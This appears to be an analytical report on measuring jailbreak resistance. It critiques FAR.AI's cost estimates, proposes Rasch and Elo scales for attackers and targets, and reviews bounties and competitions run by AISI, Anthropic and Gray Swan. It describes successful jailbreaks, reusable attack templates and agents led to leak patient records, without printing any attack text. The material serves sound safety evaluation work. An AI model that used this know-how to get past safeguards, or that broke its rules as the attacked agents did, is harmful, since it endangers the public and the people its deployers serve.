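The correction *D* depends on how many techniques the successful candidates share. For example, if one jailbreak combines techniques A, B and C and an equally good one combines A, B and D, they share two of four techniques, an overlap of 0.5. They count as 1.33 distinct jailbreaks instead of two, so *D* is 2 / 1.33 = 1.5. *D* would range from 1 with no overlap to 2 with complete overlap.

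The team reasons that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is true if the provider is about to fix one of them, but the correction for similarity probably doesn't belong in an estimate of how many tries a random search takes. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random will need about 50 tries whether or not the 20 resemble one another.

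The correction also grows with the number of successes. For *m* equally good jailbreaks, with an overlap of *r* between every pair, it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\,r$$

With an overlap of 0.2, the last two terms of the formula come to 100 × 2.8 = 280 if 10 of 1,000 candidates work, and 10 × 20.8 = 208 if 100 work. Ten times as many working jailbreaks would lower that total by only about a quarter, so the formula can make a very weak model look not much worse than a fairly weak one.

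### What the two searches found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert-guided pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the effect of expertise. With expert guidance, the share of candidates that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Someone drawing from the red-teamer's list would need fewer than three tries on average for either model, and the difference between $58 and $278 would probably matter little to them. But all 500 expert-guided candidates came from one person, and another expert might have done better or worse.

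The red-teamer generally had more success where random search had also done well. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective. But the red-teamer worked with the same 67 techniques as the random search, and so had little chance to find a different kind of weakness.

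The $58 and $278 are simple averages, calculated like the cost per success in the TRACE study. The price formula instead estimates, separately for each domain, what one attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, modelled cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, modelled cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
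| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The two methods can give very different costs. For Grok in the cyber domain, the average cost is $24 and the modelled cost is $206. The modelled cost includes a longer confirmation and rises when successful candidates resemble one another. The two weaker models, Gemini and Grok, are also closer in modelled cost. Gemini's average cost is almost five times Grok's, but its modelled costs are only two to three times as high, perhaps partly because of the correction for near-duplicates.

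FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that claim. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Filters probably explain much of the resistance in biology. When the team sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's provider blocked more than 80% before the model could answer, and Gemini's blocked nearly all. Gemini's provider blocked almost nothing in the other domains. Anthropic blocked every request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains. OpenAI blocked few of the chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 candidate jailbreaks in that domain, so its other safeguards must have stopped them.

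### More than $14,200

Timm and colleagues give the same cost, over $14,200, for every case where random search found no universal jailbreak. These results are censored, so they treat the figure as a lower bound.

The bound comes from the same calculation as the one for Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red-teaming. After 1,000 random candidates have failed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. At about $43 per candidate, that comes to $14,200.

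Even so, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The team describes $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but it is strictly a lower bound on average spending. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of that amount.

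The $14,200 bound is also less firm than the 333. It is identical for four models from four companies, which presumably don't all charge the same per attempt. It also stays the same when the attacker screens candidates first, although a candidate that fails the screen takes only eight attempts instead of 103. Where the search did find jailbreaks, screening cut the modelled cost to between a fifth and an eleventh of the cost without it.

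This affects the claim that the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold. In the chemical domain, $14,200 is 139 times Grok's modelled cost of $102. But if the attacker skips the screen, Grok's cost rises to $719 and the ratio falls to about 20. The true ratio could still be far above a hundred, because nobody knows what a universal jailbreak for the two stronger models would have cost. The evidence that those models resist this set of attacks better is the count of 0 against 18 and 63, which doesn't depend on the price formula.

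The bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from these 67 techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak, which may have used something outside the set, has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible and left out adaptive attacks because they cost more to run. The team expects adaptive attacks to work better against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

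### What the price leaves out

The dollar figures include only the cost of using the models, not the work of collecting the techniques, writing the software that combines them, preparing the requests or building the judge. Timm and colleagues accept that, for anyone without their tools, the figures show only which model is harder to break.

The relative difference in cost between models depends on whether the attacker already has the tools. Suppose he pays a programmer $10,000 to build similar software. Using the average costs, his first universal jailbreak then costs $10,058 for Grok and $10,278 for Gemini, a difference of about 2%. If a friend gives him the software, Gemini costs nearly five times as much as Grok. The published prices fit an attacker who gets the tools for free or has already spread their cost over many searches.

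These estimates may also count work that a real attacker would skip. Someone who wants help with one project can start using a jailbreak after a few good answers, without sending another hundred harmful requests to prove that it works 75% of the time. The formula leaves out the accounts an attacker might lose by sending those requests.

### Rankings and prices under other assumptions

The team varied the settings of its formula one at a time. The number of requests in the first screen had a large effect on the median cost across the five domains.

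| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the standard setting) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

Grok is cheaper to break in every row, but Gemini's price varies more than elevenfold across the screen settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed above $12,000 at every setting. The precision of the confirmation affects the price about as much as the screen does. At the precisions the team tried, the attacker needed between 21 and 441 requests to confirm a jailbreak, and the price rose roughly in proportion. The order of the models again didn't change.

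Raising the universality threshold lowers the estimated price of finding a reusable jailbreak, even though it makes the attacker's goal harder. With the other settings unchanged, the sample-size formula requires 142 requests at a threshold of 60%, 103 at 75% and only 25 at 90%. Fewer jailbreaks pass at a higher threshold, but confirming one takes so many fewer requests that the estimated price still falls. Any jailbreak that works on 90% of requests also works on 75%, so finding one that meets the lower threshold can't cost more. The estimate is higher at the lower threshold because it includes the cost of the statistical test as well as the search.

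For these reasons, the price labels deserve less trust than the ranking. FAR.AI calls a safeguard weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000, and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards count as moderate at $581. If the attacker skips the screen, the cost rises to $6,200 and the same safeguards count as strong, even though the team had found universal jailbreaks for them.

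### A minimum for developers

Alongside the prices, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets no price. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't meet the standard in July.

The standard is based on what other companies already do. Timm and colleagues recommend combining filters and reasoning monitors with monitors of the model's internal activity. Developers have publicly described such methods, and some already use them in their products. A company whose model fails therefore can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better.

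Passing means less because the standard covers only static attacks and doesn't define "easily found" in attempts or dollars. A developer that trained its filters on the 67 published types of technique might pass without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. FAR.AI plans to add new attacks over time, which would help, but passes under different versions wouldn't be comparable.

The July prices are for models that now have successors, and tests of the newer models don't always measure cost. FAR.AI's own November study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, gives success rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical misuse, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Converting those percentages into the cost of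 a universal jailbreak would require knowing what each attempt costs and whether the successful attacks would work again on other requests.

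## Placing attackers and models on one scale

FAR.AI's prices show what one kind of attacker would spend on four models, but not how a more skilled attacker would have done or how the same attacker would do against a fifth model. To predict those results, testers need a number for each attacker, a number for each target, and a rule that turns the two numbers into a chance of success. FAIR has such a rule, but its numbers are often guesses, whereas exam designers and chess federations estimate theirs from results.

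### The Rasch model

Exam designers need to compare students who answered different questions. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, every student has an ability and every question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. For jailbreaks, the attacker takes the student's place and the target takes the question's. With *C* for the attacker's capability and *R* for the target's resistance, the model is

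$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-R)}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=C-R$$

where *p* is the chance of success. The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. A 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of 3, is 1.1. Both *C* and *R* are in units of log-odds, called logits.

| *C* − *R* | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
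| +2 | 88% |
| +3 | 95% |

In FAIR, an attacker whose capability exceeds the target model's resistance always succeeds. In the Rasch model, such an attacker usually succeeds, and the size of the gap determines how often.

One attraction of the Rasch model is that its estimate of a student's ability should stay the same when the rest of the population gets better or worse, as *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains in using the model to build a university test. FAIR's percentiles lack this property. If a thousand incompetent people took up hacking, a control's FAIR rating would rise, but under the Rasch model the distance between the control and anyone already on the scale would stay the same.

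*CWE-bench* (2026) fitted the model to results from AI agents that had each attempted the same 250 security tasks four times. Because every agent attempted every task, ranking the agents by estimated ability gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. The common scale also allowed agents to be compared with tasks. It placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent, so that agent is expected to fail each of them more than half the time.

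### Estimating positions from results

Suppose two attackers each make many attempts against two targets, with these success rates:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 50% |
| Novice | 50% | 10% |

Against X, the expert's odds of success are 9 to 1 and the novice's are even. Against Y, the expert's odds are even and the novice's are 1 to 9. The expert's odds are nine times the novice's on both targets, so the expert is ln 9, or 2.2 logits, more capable. By the same reasoning, Y is 2.2 logits more resistant than X. If the novice had succeeded 40% of the time against Y instead of 10%, the expert's odds would be nine times the novice's on X but only 1.5 times on Y, and no single number could describe the difference in capability between the two attackers.

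Real results are never this neat, so a computer searches for the positions that make the observed results most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between positions, so adding 5 to every position leaves them unchanged.

The model can also predict the result of a pairing that nobody has tested. If the expert had never attacked X, the other three results would still imply a 90% success rate. This works only if the pairings overlap. If the expert had attacked only Y and the novice only X, each succeeding half the time, the expert might be far more skilled than the novice and Y far more resistant than X, or all four might be at the same point on the scale.

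Testers who average such incomplete results can get the ranking badly wrong. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, describes a strong system with an ability of 2, tested only on tasks of difficulty 1, and a weak system with an ability of −0.5, tested only on tasks of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability is one logit above the difficulty of its tasks, so both succeed about 73% of the time.

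Kang then simulated eight security products facing six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing and some products tested mainly on easy attacks or mainly on hard ones. The ranking by averages correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, while a model related to the Rasch model recovered the true ranking exactly. In the harshest simulation, with 70% of combinations missing, the correlation for averages fell to 0.24. Averages worked well when every system had attempted every task. Kang generated the data from the same model that recovered the ranking, so the simulation explains how averages fail but is not evidence that real attackers and targets fit the model.

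### Elo ratings for attackers

Chess federations use the same curve with larger numbers. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one logit is about 174 points. Ratings change after every game:

$$\text{new rating}=\text{old rating}+K\,(\text{result}-\text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how much each result changes the ratings. If an attacker rated 1500 faces a target rated 1700, the attacker's expected result is 0.24. With *K* set to 32, a win raises the attacker's rating by about 24 points and a loss lowers it by about 8. The target's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

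*GenAI Arena* (2024) points out that ratings updated this way depend on the order of the games. It therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the Rasch formula to pairs of competitors and fits all the results at once. Because this model gives each competitor a single strength for the whole period, it suits a fixed program better than a human red-teamer who improves during the test.

LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) put thousands of human players on such a scale. In its game, players try to persuade a model to say a forbidden word. The opponent in each round is a combination of a model and a prompt, whose strengths add up:

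$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{player}-(\text{model}+\text{prompt})$$

With 20 models and 50 prompts, there are 1,000 possible opponents, but the formula needs only 70 numbers to describe them. This saves a great deal of testing, provided that a prompt which is one logit harder on one model is one logit harder on all of them. (The description also counts a forfeit as a win for the player, which is presumably a slip.)

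A similar formula could include a number for the judge's strictness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a version of the Rasch model that places online comments, survey questions and the people rating the comments on one scale. But a single number for each judge could not have corrected for the differences between the judges Nguyen and colleagues compared, because which judge was more lenient depended on the attack.

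Unbroken targets are also hard to place, because the position that best fits a complete lack of successes is infinitely high. FAR.AI's search, for example, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models on head-to-head comparisons, keeps every rating finite by adding a small penalty for extreme values. But an unbroken target's rating would then depend largely on the penalty the tester chose. Reporting a lower limit would be more honest, as with any censored result.

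### Using a benchmark to measure the gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, placed attackers and targets on one scale using a general benchmark instead of estimating their positions from attacks. Each model's capability is represented by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. In each pairing, one language model attacks another with methods that imitate a human red-teamer. The first version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered over 500 pairs, and the February 2026 revision covers over 600.

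If *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>t</sub> are the scores of the attacker and the target, the capability gap is

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{s_a}{1-s_a}-\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

An attacker that scores 70% has a gap of 0.85 over a target that scores 50%. For each target, the team then fits a straight line through the results of its attackers:

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=k\cdot\text{gap}+b$$

This resembles the Rasch model but adds a slope *k*, which converts benchmark logits into attack logits, and an intercept *b*, which is the log-odds of success when the attacker and the target have equal scores, as when a model attacks a copy of itself.

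More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. Success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of the benchmark, perhaps because the attacks rely on persuasion. The pattern had exceptions, and the team classed some targets as outliers.

The team summarises the fits with a median line of slope 1.73 and intercept −0.79. When the attacker is one logit below the target, the log-odds of success are −1.73 − 0.79 = −2.52, a success rate of about 7%. The rate rises to 31% at equal capability and 72% when the attacker is one logit above.

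These percentages conflict with the study's appendix. The appendix also defines *b* as the intercept, but *b* is positive for 19 of the 23 targets that were not outliers. Its median is 1.23, which implies a success rate of 77% at equal capability instead of 31%. The −0.79 may actually be the gap at which half of the attacks succeed, since a line with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of 1.23 reaches 50% at a similar gap of −0.71.

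| Gap | Success if −0.79 is the intercept | Success if −0.79 is the gap for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 41% |
| 0 | 31% | 80% |
| +1 | 72% | 96% |

The second column of percentages agrees much better with the fits for individual targets. Both columns have the same slope, so doubt about which is correct doesn't affect the finding that better attackers do better, but it does greatly affect forecasts.

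### Will people stop being able to jailbreak models?

Panfilov and colleagues predict that attackers whose capability stays fixed, such as humans, may become ineffective as models improve. They place a human on the scale by assuming a benchmark score of 0.898, or 2.18 logits. The two readings of the median line then give these success rates against better and better targets:

| Target's benchmark score | Gap for a human | Success if −0.79 is the intercept | Success if −0.79 is the gap for 50% |
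|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| 90% | −0.02 | 30% | 79% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% | 51% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% | 6% |

Attack success eventually falls towards zero under both readings, but a target that scores 95% is fairly safe under one, while attacks on it succeed half the time under the other.

The study gives no source for the 0.898. It matches a published estimate of human experts' score on MMLU, the older and easier test that MMLU-Pro is based on. Even an accurate score would describe experts answering questions in their own fields, which has little to do with jailbreaking. Someone who knows no organic chemistry but has spent two years attacking chatbots may be better at jailbreaking than a good chemist who gives up after the first refusal.

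The choice matters because log-odds magnify differences near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 90% to 95% adds as many logits as raising it from 50% to 68%. If a skilled human red-teamer should be placed at 95% instead of 89.8%, the forecast against a target that scores 95% would rise from 11% to 31% under the first reading, and from 51% to 80% under the second. A few errors in the benchmark's answer key could have a similar effect.

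Human capability may not stay fixed either. People learn from one another's attacks, and they can use language models to write new ones. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models will make existing systems easier to attack. A person who runs such a model is at least as capable an attacker as the model, so the forecast applies best to someone working alone without one.

### Capability and resistance across models

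The forecast also assumes that a more capable target is harder to break. Davies of AISI presented evidence that this relationship is weak. Using data from a public red-teaming competition, he compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be a little more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models in a linear fit (*R*² = 0.097).

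Davies credits most of the improvement to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. He gives no *R*² for investment, so the two explanations can't be compared on that measure. His best evidence comes from a single model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its efforts, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model had the same general capability in both tests, so capability can't explain the difference. His team also found that the latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak.

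The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because they mostly concern different sides of the scale. Panfilov and colleagues' formula for a single target can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=k\,c_a+(b-k\,c_t)$$

where *c*<sub>a</sub> and *c*<sub>t</sub> are the benchmark scores of attacker and target in logits. Since *c*<sub>t</sub> is the same for every attacker, the whole bracket is a constant. If the team had recorded the wrong score for the target, the line would have fitted just as well, with a different *b*. A good fit therefore shows that capable models make better attackers, but it can't show that capable models make better targets.

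Only a comparison between targets can show whether anything besides general capability affects resistance. The value of *b* is positive for most targets but not for others, even without the outliers. If general capability were all that mattered, *b* would be the same for every target, so something else must affect resistance. This fits well with Davies's explanation that some developers put more work into safeguards.

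The low *R*² doesn't rule out a real effect of capability either. Suppose a model's resistance is the sum of its capability and an independent safeguard effect with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. If capability has a standard deviation of 3 logits across a group of models, it explains 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 80% of the variation in resistance. In a group of more similar models, where capability has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, it explains only 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 10%. If the competition mostly involved leading models, its results might not show a relationship that is visible between small models and large ones.

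The forecast about humans keeps the attacker the same and changes the target, so it depends on the part of the formula with the weakest support. Even if newer models turn out to be harder for people to break, that may be because their developers have also improved the filters. A better test would have the same people attack models of very different capability, all with the same safeguards.

### Where one scale fails

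AISI's biology result is a problem for any scale that gives each target a single resistance. Suppose targets P and Q face the same attackers equally often in two domains:

| | Success rate in biology | Success rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Target P | 12% | 88% |
| Target Q | 50% | 50% |

Attackers succeed in half of all attempts on each target, so the model gives P and Q the same resistance. Adding a difficulty for each domain, as LMSYS does for each prompt, would predict success rates of 31% in biology and 69% elsewhere for both targets, and all four predictions would be wrong. Testers can avoid this by estimating a separate resistance for each combination of target and domain, but they need more data.

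Attackers have specialities as well. Imagine a persuader, who is good at talking a model round, and a programmer, who automates unusual disguises for requests:

| | Target M | Target N |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 80% | 20% |
| Programmer | 20% | 80% |

The persuader usually beats model M, M usually resists the programmer, the programmer usually beats model N, and N usually resists the persuader. If each winner must be above the loser on the scale, the persuader must be above himself. The Rasch model handles this cycle by placing all four at the same point and predicting a 50% chance of success for each pairing.

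*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study of faulty benchmark questions, gives a way to detect such cases. It proves that if the total score contains all the information about a test taker's ability, there is only one underlying ability and the Rasch model applies. Results on any two questions should then be positively correlated. In the table above, attackers who do well against M do badly against N, so the correlation is negative and the single scale fails this check.

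Milder reversals occur in practice. Panfilov and colleagues found that the ranking of attack methods changed on more robust targets. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, and the version that was more resistant to one attack was less resistant to another, so a scale fitted to one attack would have predicted the wrong order for the other.

The order can also change when all attackers have the same kind of skill. Some targets yield only to experts, while others comply now and then with anybody. Kang's simulations allow for this by giving each task its own slope:

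$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,(C-R)$$

When two targets have different slopes, which one is safer can depend on the attacker, even if their resistance is the same. For example, suppose two targets have a resistance of 1, but the first has a slope *a* of 3 and the second has a slope of 0.5. An attacker with a capability of 0 succeeds 5% of the time against the first and 38% against the second. An attacker with a capability of 2 succeeds 95% of the time against the first and 62% against the second. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* fits a separate slope to each target, so the same can happen with its targets.

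Measuring capability and resistance separately in each domain quickly increases the amount of data needed. With 20 attackers, 10 targets and five domains, a single scale has 29 numbers to estimate, since one of the 30 positions can be set to zero. Giving each target a separate resistance in each domain raises that to 69, and also giving each attacker a separate capability in each domain raises it to 145. Human red-teamers rarely produce enough results to estimate so many numbers, because a single success can take hours.

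A scale is more likely to hold if it covers only one domain and one broad type of attack. Testers can check the scale by leaving out some of the pairings, predicting their results from the rest, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. If the errors are large and mostly involve the same attackers or targets, the testers should publish the table of results without the ratings.

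## Whom human and automated red-teamers represent

A red team is a sample of attackers, though almost never a random one. Its results apply directly only to the people who took part, so a developer who wants to extend them to other attackers has to ask how those attackers differ from the team.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes correct for the difference between a red team and real attackers. Suppose 40 of a team's 100 members are experts, each with a 10% chance of breaking a target within a week, and the other 60 are newcomers, each with a 0.5% chance. The average chance across the team is 4.3%. In a population where one attacker in a hundred is an expert, it would be about 0.6%. But the correction requires knowing how many real attackers are experts, which nobody does, and it can't provide results for kinds of attackers missing from the team.

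Red teams usually leave out some kinds of attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by who took part, listing nine with experts in a relevant field, four with expert red-teamers and two with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. None of these groups closely resembles a criminal gang. An older review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), found that a team's membership and resources can bias which risks it finds, and that there were no standards for disclosing them.

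### Larger teams have faster winners

A team's result can describe how its average member did, how its best member did, or whether anyone succeeded. Only the average is unaffected by the size of the team.

Suppose half of people need more than 100 hours to break a target, but about one in six needs less than 30. Everyone starts at the same time and works alone. The table gives medians and assumes that the hours people need follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 in natural logarithms.

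| Testers | Hours a typical tester needs | Hours the fastest tester needs | Hours the whole team has spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 17 | 170 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.2 | 2,200 |

The thousand testers are no more skilled than the ten, but the fastest of the thousand is nearly eight times as fast as the fastest of the ten. A developer could accurately report that the target withstood a combined 2,200 hours of attack, and a critic could accurately reply that someone broke it in about two hours.

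The winner may also just have been lucky. If a hundred people each had the same 1% chance of success per hour, the first success would still come after about an hour on average. Testing the winner on a second target would help show whether he is skilled.

The average result across red-teamers is the right figure for predicting how many isolated attackers will succeed. The best result better indicates what a professional could do. For a universal jailbreak, the first success by anyone matters most, since others can copy it.

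### AISI's experts

The AISI experts who developed the ten-minute and seven-hour attacks are probably near the top of the skill range. Both attacks aimed at biological misuse, and AISI says the seven-hour attack took about 40 times as much expert effort.

Davies describes a team that had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies and looks for new attacks every day. It has worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, reporting weaknesses and helping to fix them. Its members therefore start with the public attacks, their own earlier ones and probably some knowledge of how the defences work. By late 2025 they had broken every system they tested. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this.

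One timing per model is weak evidence unless the gap between models is large. If repeated timings of the same target varied as much as the testers in the table do, two equally strong targets would differ by a factor of three or more about half the time, ten or more about one time in six, and forty or more about 3% of the time. The fortyfold difference is therefore unlikely to be chance. The tenfold difference between providers' latest models, 30 minutes against five hours, could more easily be chance.

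The team had also changed between the two tests. Davies says his side came up with more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. If the experts had improved by the second test, the fortyfold figure understates how much harder the newer system would have been for them six months earlier.

The team was still succeeding in 2026, when it developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that AISI found universal cyber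 jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing for the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours.

The earlier seven-hour result came from a test on biology, which companies tend to defend most heavily (one model took the team five hours there and ten minutes elsewhere), while the six-hour result came from a test on hacking. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

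### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has recruited far more people, with a wider range of skill. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme for a prototype of the company's filters. Anthropic received 800 applications, used a language model to score most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Most of those invited had tried jailbreaking before, and some hunted for bugs full time. An estimated 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

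The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions at that standard. When full detail was required, the most successful participant answered six questions across all his reports combined.

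The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so these red-teamers were attacking a system that Anthropic could hardly have released.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week and challenged participants to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, then succeeded. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that a second was a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

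The 339 jailbreakers in Anthropic's main account of the results are only the people who answered at least one question, according to a footnote.

| Population | People | Estimated hours | Answered all eight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who tried | 13,960 | over 10,000 | 4 | 0.03% |
| People who answered at least one question | 339 | 3,700 | 4 | 1.2% |

The choice of population changes the success rate about fortyfold. Anthropic left out the other 13,621 visitors to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. This is sensible, since many visitors probably typed a few messages and left. But the filter selects people by their results, so it excludes experienced attackers who failed the first question and keeps beginners who passed it by luck.

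The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the demonstration produced one, but these numbers are too small to show that open recruitment finds better attackers. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The conditions also differed. An automatic grader told visitors to the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough, while people in the bounty usually got feedback once and could then resubmit. Anthropic also left the demonstration's filters unchanged all week so that visitors could keep working on the same target.

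### What later bounties found

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports further bounties that Anthropic ran on four systems. The first was a version of the older design, with separate filters for the request and the reply. The second, the "exchange" system, judged each reply together with the request. The third saved money by using two stages and sending only suspicious exchanges to its better filter. The fourth also read the model's internal activity. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

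| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The discovery times are successful red-teamers' estimates of their own hours, and they exclude everyone who found nothing. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total attacking the final system, but the one who found a serious weakness in it needed 30 hours.

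Those 30 hours are also the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shortest of thirteen discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one. Anthropic's researchers recognise that such figures depend on the amount of testing, and rely mainly on vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The older design's rate was nearly four times the final system's. The improvement is likely but not certain, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

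For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight bounty questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top prize to $35,000.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but a footnote to the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result held for its participants, but a developer who had assumed it held for all attackers would have been wrong within months.

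### The Gray Swan competition

The largest of these tests is the least informative about individual attackers. It was a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with AISI as a sponsor. Participants tried to make AI agents (models that can use tools and act for a user) break their rules, such as by showing one patient another patient's medical records. That is a broader goal than jailbreaking.

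*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Entrants repeatedly got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour. The average entrant made about 900 attempts and succeeded about 31 times.

That average could result from almost any spread of skill. The total would be about the same if every entrant had succeeded 31 times, or if 50 had succeeded a thousand times each and the other 1,950 had averaged about six. An older exercise suggests that an uneven split is closer to the truth. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 crowdworkers, a minority of whom produced most of the attacks. Some workers were also much more effective than others, even after allowing for how many attacks each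 made. A success rate calculated from all the attacks in such a dataset mostly describes the people who sent the most.

Some of Gray Swan's prizes rewarded the total number of successful attacks, which would have encouraged entrants who found a reusable text to paste it into one scenario after another. The researchers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across at least five behaviours and two models. One short template succeeded on 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 62,000 successes therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries.

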